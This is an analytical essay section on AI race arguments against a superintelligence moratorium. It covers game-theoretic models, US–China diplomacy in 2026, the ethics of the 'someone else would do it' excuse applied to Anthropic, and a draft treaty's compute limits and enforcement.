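Perhaps the most common argument against a halt is that other developers would carry on. A call to stop is most likely to persuade developers who already worry about safety. If they stop, less careful developers would take the lead and reach superintelligence first. The first superintelligence may matter most, because its owner could use it to keep everyone else behind, or because it could escape control before anyone built a safer one. So everyone would be in more danger than if the careful developers had kept going. On this argument, using the previous section's terms, f is higher than p, because a failed campaign may still persuade the careful developers, and m is high for any moratorium that leaves some developers out.

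A weaker version of the argument is only that stopping is useless. If rivals are just as careful and almost as fast, a developer that stops changes who builds the technology but hardly changes the danger. Arguing that stopping makes things worse also requires showing that the rivals are more reckless or would do worse things with an AI they controlled.

### Companies and countries

Amodei makes the argument first about companies and then about countries in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes of companies, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." A company that believes this will not want to stop alone, and Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally the following month. But like Decker's argument, this one gives no reason to oppose a law that binds every company, and Amodei wants a common legal framework to manage the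 race between companies in democracies.

The race between countries is therefore the one that counts against a moratorium. Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He sees no way to persuade these countries to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement.

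He has two separate fears about an authoritarian victory. One is that haste could produce an AI that nobody controls. The other is that the AI could work perfectly and the Chinese Communist Party could use it to repress its own people and dominate other countries, which would be terrible even if there were no risk of extinction.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, disputes the second fear. It argues that other countries should ask whether a country is aggressive, since authoritarianism describes how it treats its own citizens. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims. Still, a government might behave differently if it had an overwhelming military advantage, so its past restraint is only limited comfort. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about restricting chip exports but objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology*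 that such an adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

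A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e / μ. The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a slightly more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at

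s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this figure, or zero if μ is at least e × n. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Under this formula, the risk is higher when there are more teams, when they mind losing more, and when capability matters less compared with cutting corners (a low μ).

With μ set to 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

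| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and two equally capable teams take almost no precautions. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later model, finds that publishing capabilities can also help, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

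The model does not support the claim that stopping makes things worse. With enmity at 1 and nobody knowing any capabilities, the risk is 67% with three teams and 50% with two, so everyone is safer if one of three teams withdraws. If one of two teams instead takes full precautions while the other keeps its safety level at 0.5, the risk falls from 50% to about 44%. But the careful team's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight, which is why nobody in the model wants to stop alone.

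The difference arises because Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams are alike. Suppose instead that a careful company would run a 10% risk of disaster and a careless one 40%, and that each has an even chance of arriving first. The overall risk is 25%. If the careful company withdraws, the risk rises to 40%, unless the careless company becomes more careful without a competitor. The withdrawal helps only if the careless company's risk falls below 25%. The effect of withdrawing therefore depends more on how careful the remaining developers are, and how they respond, than on whether there is a race.

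A rule that bound both teams would avoid the problem. In the two-team case with enmity at 1, each team's expected payoff in the race is 0.25. If both had to take full precautions, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be 0.5.

### When a state would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition. The paper's main change to the older model is that a disaster can be much worse than losing to a rival.

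The players are two states, one of which may be ahead. Each chooses once, either to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a pausing state that wins has no such risk. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if the other wins safely, and −C if either state loses control. W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C has no upper limit.

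The chance of winning depends on the front-runner's lead, Δ, and on how uncertain the technology is, σ. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.1, this is about 4.5, so a state that had an even chance would now win 82% of the time.

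The table gives one state's expected payoff when the two are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| This state | The other state | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 0.57 rather than 0.50 if the other pauses, and 0.28 rather than 0.06 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would each get 0.50 if both paused. People who make the race argument usually have this situation in mind.

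When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a state should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the choice depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. When C is above about 8.9, a state should pause even if the other races.

With W at 1, a C of 1 means that extinction is as much worse than a rival's safe victory as that victory is worse than one's own. To pass the first threshold, a government only has to think that life under the rival's dominance is somewhat closer to victory than to extinction. The threshold is lower if losing is less disastrous, falling to about 0.8 when W is 0.7. People who think an authoritarian victory would be almost as bad as extinction have a low C, and for them the race remains a trap.

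A lead also changes the result. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It should then pause once C passes about 1.4, even if the trailing state races, because the leader would still win 62% of the time. The trailing state would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Between those two values, only the leader pauses, and the chance of losing control falls from 15% to under 6%. The race argument implies the opposite, but this result depends on the leader still being able to win after pausing.

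That assumption seriously limits what we can learn about moratoriums from this model. If both states pause, they still build a superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe because the extra time is assumed to solve alignment completely. This is closer to careful development than to a ban. If pausing only cut the risk from 15% to 8% and the racer kept the same advantage, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 4.1.

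Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. This evidence shows concern among researchers and the public, and some official interest, but gives little indication of how the American and Chinese leaders would compare losing control with losing the race.

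### If rivals can respond

In both models the players choose once, but real companies and governments can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits.

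If the danger is low, the model's only equilibrium is a race. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firm in front advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. The firms do this purely for profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

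A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. If one is unsafe and avoids disaster, it earns 121.6 and the safe player earns 5.4. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if they avoid disaster. When the chance of disaster is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between these figures either outcome is stable. The thresholds are so high partly because a disaster only reduces the player's earnings to zero, which makes extinction no worse than bankruptcy in the game.

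Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. The companies get through this period in 18 months if they race, or in 69 months under a common rule that sets how much computing power each may use to make its AI more capable. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures show how the model behaves rather than how dangerous AI is.

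If one company follows the rule alone, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the industry gets part of the reduction in risk. Here, too, stopping alone helps less than stopping together but does not backfire. Gan warns that this result depends on the prize for winning, and that rivals' responses may not reinforce one company's restraint. In the model, slower development is not necessarily safer, because it gives safety research more time but also means living longer with each dangerous system.

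Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can make development safer but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from going faster. Even if every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

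### How much worse is a rival's victory?

The race argument also weakens as the speaker's own estimate of the danger rises. If a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the rival does not rule anyone. The fear of foreign domination applies only if the rival keeps control, which is less likely the more dangerous the technology is.

Let a be the chance of extinction if the careful developer wins, and b the chance if the rival wins. Let L be how bad the rival's rule would be, as a share of how bad extinction would be. If the careful developer would certainly have won, stopping alone changes the expected loss from a to

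b + (1 − b) × L

Suppose L is 0.3 and the rival is always ten percentage points more likely to kill everyone. Handing over the lead then raises the expected loss by 0.34 if the risks are 10% and 20%, but by only 0.13 if they are 80% and 90%.

The formula also shows when stopping alone would help. When a is 10%, it never would, because even a rival that was certain to keep control would cause a loss of 0.3. At low levels of risk, then, the argument depends mainly on fear of the rival's rule and fairly little on the claim that the rival is careless. When a is 50%, stopping would be worthwhile if it gave the rival enough time or confidence to bring its own risk below about 29%. When a is 80%, the rival would only have to bring its risk below about 71%.

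Roussel and colleagues' model gives a similar result if racing becomes riskier but no faster. When a racing state has a 10% chance of losing control, two states that are level in the race should both pause only if C is above about 2.9. When the chance is 50%, they should both pause even if extinction is no worse than losing, and a state should pause alone if C is above about 0.7.

Someone who believes the risk is very high can still find the argument strong if they think nearly all of it comes from other developers. If a is 10% and b is 90%, handing over the lead raises the loss by 0.83. But this assumes that one particular developer is much safer than the others, and a general warning that nobody knows how to align superintelligence counts against that assumption.

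Whatever the level of risk, the race argument gives little reason to oppose a joint halt that each side can verify, unless one adds, as Amodei does, that the rival would never agree or would cheat. Whether the rival would agree and comply depends on diplomacy and verification, and the existence of a race is not enough to show that it wouldn't.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticises people who think AI will inevitably seek power for mistaking a vague argument about incentives for a proof, yet his claim that authoritarian states would keep going is also a short argument about incentives. He also thinks a global agreement on biological weapons might be possible, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." Presumably they do not want to lose control of a superintelligence either, but a pause in AI would require them to give up far more, so they might still reject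 one even if they accepted an agreement on biological weapons.

### The American lead

How long the United States could stop without losing its lead depends on whether the lead is measured in chips or models. In January 2026, Amodei thought China was several years behind in its ability to mass-produce advanced AI chips. But at the end of 2026, the best publicly available Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

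Amodei wants democracies to deny China chips and the machines that make them, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He thinks this could work for a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. But democracies could also use that lead to pause. The argument from competition with China is therefore weak against a unilateral halt of two months, though it is strong against one of ten years.

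The lag in models may also understate the time available. It measures how long Chinese developers take to match what Americans have already shown is possible, and they might advance more slowly with nobody ahead of them. But the theft that Christiano fears could eliminate the lead in a day.

### What the two governments say

In January 2026, Amodei described even substantial slowing as "fundamentally untenable", but in September he called on the industry to slow down. The next day, President Trump played down the need for controls. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted there could be some guardrails but said "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that a divided Congress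 had done little about AI, and thinks major laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident.

President Xi urged safeguards when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but that is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses "AI", so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in the usual sense.

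Within a week, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and that the United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

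In the clearest commitment, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Keeping this commitment would not require either country to slow its development of superintelligence.

So Amodei's prediction that China would keep going remains untested, because the United States has not offered to stop if China does. In public, Trump has been more hostile to shared rules than Xi. Xi's statements are weak evidence that China would accept a halt, since the country that is behind gains if the one ahead slows down, and calling for coordination commits him to very little. If Trump believes the predicted disasters won't happen, racing is the better choice for him in all of these models, and a Chinese offer to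 stop would not change that unless he also came to believe the warnings.

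## Is it better that cautious people build it?

As long as governments decline to stop the race to build superintelligence, anyone who fears it has to decide whether to help build it. People who do help sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, a phrase they use for two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. The replaceability argument is that if careful people refuse the work, someone less careful will do it. The division-of-labour argument is that researchers should do research and leave campaigning to others.

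### Two people and two tasks

Only the division of labour involves comparative advantage as economists define it. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less of their other work to do it than anyone else would.

Suppose Ana is an alignment researcher and Ben is a campaigner for a moratorium. In a week, Ana can run six useful experiments or hold three useful meetings with legislators. Ben can run one experiment or hold two meetings. Ana is better at both tasks, but she gives up two experiments for each meeting she holds, while Ben gives up only half of one. Over ten weeks, they achieve more of both if Ben only campaigns and Ana mostly does research than if each splits their time evenly.

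| How they spend ten weeks | Experiments | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their time equally | 35 | 25 |
| Ana researches for eight weeks and campaigns for two; Ben only campaigns | 48 | 26 |

This gives Ana a good reason to spend little time on the campaign, and perhaps to say nothing about it, but no reason to oppose it. The arrangement is worthwhile only if Ben's meetings do some good, so a researcher who relies on it is assuming that they do. If Ana tells a newspaper that a moratorium would be a mistake, she makes Ben's meetings less useful and gets no more experiments done. If she believes a moratorium would do harm, she should oppose it whether or not she is good at campaigning.

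Even the case for silence is fairly weak, because signing a statement takes minutes. If Ana gave up an hour of a 40-hour week, she would lose about a seventh of an experiment. Legislators may also listen more closely to someone who builds the systems than to a professional campaigner, and few campaigners could have drawn as much attention as Coxon's resignation did. If so, insiders have a comparative advantage in giving warnings. A better excuse for Ana's silence would be that, by speaking out, she might lose a job in which she does a lot of good.

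### George the chemist

The best-known example of replaceability comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973), George is a new chemistry PhD in poor health who can't find work, and the strain on his family is harming his small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push the research harder. The physicist Hans Bethe gave a similar reason for working on the hydrogen bomb.

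If only the results matter, George should apparently take the job. Ignoring his salary, accepting is better only if the chance that the laboratory finds a replacement is greater than the harm George would do divided by the harm the replacement would do. If George would do 60% as much harm as his replacement, the chance of replacement has to be above 60%. Williams sets it at 100%, which makes the case much simpler than most real ones.

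The formula also shows that George can take credit only for the difference between himself and his replacement. An engineer at an AI company who says "someone else would do my job" can't count all the safety work they do there as a benefit, because the replacement would have done some of it too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams objects to how a utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total good and harm they lead to, decides what George should do. Readers often mistake this for a claim that George should refuse. The utilitarian holds George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and requires him to set aside one of his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning George's wholeness as a person who acts on his own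 commitments.

Utilitarians might reply that George's guilt, or the bad example he would set, could make it better for him to refuse the job. Williams rejects this reply in the passage abridged as *Against Utilitarianism*. He argues that George is too obscure to set an example, and that if taking the job really is best, a utilitarian should regard George's guilt as irrational and give it little weight.

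Williams offers George little beyond advice to consult his commitments, which some students found unsatisfying, according to the teaching notes in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019). Williams's objection also depends on what a person's commitments are, so it has more force for an engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence than for Amodei, who has wanted AI's medical benefits since he entered the field.

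### Glover's reply to the excuse

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, thought that consequences should decide such cases. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003) opens with a scientist who agrees to improve chemical and biological weapons and correctly says that somebody else would otherwise do it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that, for Glover, an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thinks people are much too quick to conclude that their own acts make no difference.

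The scientist could have looked for more useful work instead of taking the job, while the other candidates might not have bothered. His taking it may also make weapons research seem more acceptable to colleagues who respect him. If he refuses on principle, he is free to campaign against the research, but he will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns after taking the job. If he takes it planning to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

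Glover accepts that these effects won't always be enough. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter far more. By this standard, the excuse is weaker for the well-known researchers who run AI companies than for the unknown engineers who work in them.

Side effects can also build on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Similarly, each respected researcher who refuses to work on superintelligence might make it a little easier for the next one to refuse. It is very hard to predict when a spiral will start or how far it will go.

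Glover also considers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people, which adds up to the same harm as stealing one lunch.

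The same calculation can be done for an AI company. By Gowers's way of counting, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million deaths. If a company with 4,000 employees raises the risk by one point and they all contribute equally, each is responsible for the equivalent of 20,000 deaths. If it lowers the risk by a point, each can take credit for saving the equivalent of 20,000 lives. Playing a small part is therefore no excuse, and the important question is whether the company raises or lowers the risk.

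### The Race to the Top

If George takes the job, he fills an existing post and keeps the other chemist out of it. But when Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI carried on, so they added a developer without reducing the number of careless ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can make disaster more likely. Anyone defending the founding of Anthropic therefore has to show that it makes other developers more careful, or that it will win the race and use its lead well.

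In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei writes that a company run in the right way could, through its influence on the industry, lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He calls this the "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that rivals match its responsible practices to compete for the talented people those practices attract. He also argues that Anthropic's detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

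The theory is most specific about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism is plausible as long as companies are short of good researchers and those researchers care about safety. It would weaken as AI systems took over the research, because a company that needs fewer people has less reason to please them. It may also be a reason to refuse to work at any frontier company. If companies pay attention to why candidates turn them down, someone who rejected them all and told each one why might influence them too.

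Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the Race to the Top theory. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the approach still works for a company that is behind, only less powerfully.

A rough calculation shows that the theory could be entirely right about influence and Anthropic could still have made things worse by speeding up AI. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 20% without Anthropic, and rivals copy enough of its practices to bring that down to 18%. Suppose also that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's cases. If Anthropic's presence makes superintelligence arrive six months sooner, the world loses six months of that research and the risk rises to 19%. If superintelligence arrives a year sooner, the risk is back at 20%, and if it arrives two years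 sooner, the risk is about 22%.

### What rivals copied

The best evidence for the theory is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before reaching that level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to an Anthropic review described in Blockchain News. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, adds that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws also bind companies that would never have copied Anthropic willingly.

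Some of Anthropic's critics accept part of this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong contributor who thinks the company's strategy is "deeply flawed" grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the commitment that could have set it back the most. A public statement against the company that November included this among its complaints. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right in the policy to drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

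Other companies' promises have weakened too. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher finds the same pressure at Google, OpenAI and xAI, and blames a system in which companies write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. Rivals seem to copy practices that require little sacrifice. This is still useful, but a company about to build something it can't control would need to make a large sacrifice, such as stopping work on it.

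Anthropic has itself sometimes made large sacrifices. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised its record, and Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to the company's disadvantage. One, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, was to delay the general release of its Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February but allowed only a few partners working on cyber defence to use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

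The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice money for safety, but much weaker evidence that others will follow. By October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Defenders had gained a few useful months to prepare, but this episode shows no sign of a rival holding back because Anthropic did.

A more recent test of Amodei's theory is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in autumn 2026, and the White House accord calls for similar steps. If OpenAI and Google give outsiders that much access without a law requiring it, his theory will be better supported.

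### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Critics point to what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and several other founders also worked on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which described how language models improve with more data, computing power and size. DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3. People at OpenAI justified moving so fast partly by saying that somebody else would soon do the same.

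The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, disputes that. She concludes that neither Chinese companies nor the rest of Silicon Valley put vast sums into scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. Google had invented the Transformer, but its leaders hesitated. If Hao is right, people at OpenAI justified their work by pointing to competitors who were still years away, and that work helped to bring those competitors in.

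Anthropic's early conduct was more restrained. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the boom began. This episode is about the closest thing there is to a test of replaceability, and it supports both sides. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the boom by some months, but it could not prevent it, because another company was ready.

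The restraint did not last. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there until 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, that it later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and that people there eventually came to think pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

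ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's finding that Anthropic develops its AI twice as fast as it did a year earlier. Calvin's list of criticisms, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and began before he called for the industry to slow down. That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business at a leading AI company still speeds up the race.

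### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can test how AI would have developed since 2021 without Anthropic, and the alternatives are not easy to imagine. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company more careful, or just faster. Their departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while. Some of Anthropic's investors might have paid for another company's computers instead.

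It is also hard to tell whether one company copied a practice from another. Anthropic published its scaling policy shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British government was asking all the leading companies to publish their safety policies for it. The order in which the policies appeared doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind were responding to the government, to Anthropic, or to ideas already circulating among safety researchers.

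Amodei probably also sees more evidence of the good Anthropic does than of the harm. He hears from candidates who have told other companies why they chose Anthropic, and he can watch those companies change. But if an investor gives a rival another billion dollars because Claude is selling well, Amodei may never find out that Claude was the reason. So he could be honest and still overestimate how much good Anthropic does.

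Rivals' internal records of why they adopted a practice would help show whether Anthropic's example influenced them. Comparing the practices Anthropic adopted with equally cheap ones it did not adopt would also help. If rivals adopted both kinds at the same rate, Anthropic's example probably made little difference.

### Could the argument justify anything?

Glover points out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, a torturer or a gas chamber operator. If "someone else would do it" is a good enough excuse, people could use it to defend almost any wrong.

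Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, similarly argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. Zarkesh explains how this can happen among people who mean well. If they believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic to them, and so does each compromise that helps.

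This argument is flawed because it always compares a company with a rival. Suppose the two companies in the earlier example, with risks of 10% and 40%, both cut corners under pressure until their risks reach 30% and 60%. The careful company is still 30 percentage points safer than its rival, so the argument for staying in the race looks as strong as before, although the careful company has tripled its own risk.

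A limit would have to hold no matter what rivals did. Amodei offers one when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But that sentence gives no level of risk at which the company would stop, and it leaves the judgement to the company. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made a more definite promise to pause, but it gave that promise up in the face of competition.

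Some people would rather refuse outright to take part in building AI. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks it can be self-indulgent, because others may suffer so that one person can avoid complicity. In the case of AI, refusing would harm others if it left a more dangerous developer in the lead, but not if it left the risk unchanged.

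In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares says he doesn't know whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely, but he is sure that anyone who does has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

This is a sensible demand, and it separates the replaceability argument from opposition to a moratorium. The argument works only while someone else is free to do the job, and a halt that bound every developer would leave no one free to do it. George had to take the laboratory's existence as given because he could not close it, but the head of a leading AI company has at least some influence over whether the race continues. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states might build AI first,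 that the benefits are large, and that safe AI is possible. He might be right about all of these, but none of them follows from his being more careful than his competitors.

George might still face his dilemma under a binding halt, though. Governments have banned chemical weapons by international convention, but Schummer (2018) points out in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* that research on them is still legal and widespread, so the laboratory could still offer George the job. Schummer thinks the research is wrong even by utilitarian standards.

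## Could a moratorium be agreed and enforced?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is probably the strongest concrete plan for a moratorium. Its proposed treaty would also restrict research, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not do.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its governing council. Members would stop making general AI systems more capable, but people could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might need a couple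 of years.

### What the draft treaty would do

The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit in training.

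To enforce a moratorium, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Member countries would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. There, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Inspectors would have to be on site until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

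An H100 working at half its top speed performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit. That makes a single small cluster fairly harmless. In principle, someone could link a hundred such clusters over the internet and reach the limit in about a week, using chips that cost about $50 million. Slow connections would make this take longer, but a government could easily afford the project.

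The treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had done secret research.

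To persuade other states to join, members would at first offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could turn to "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and, as a last resort, force.

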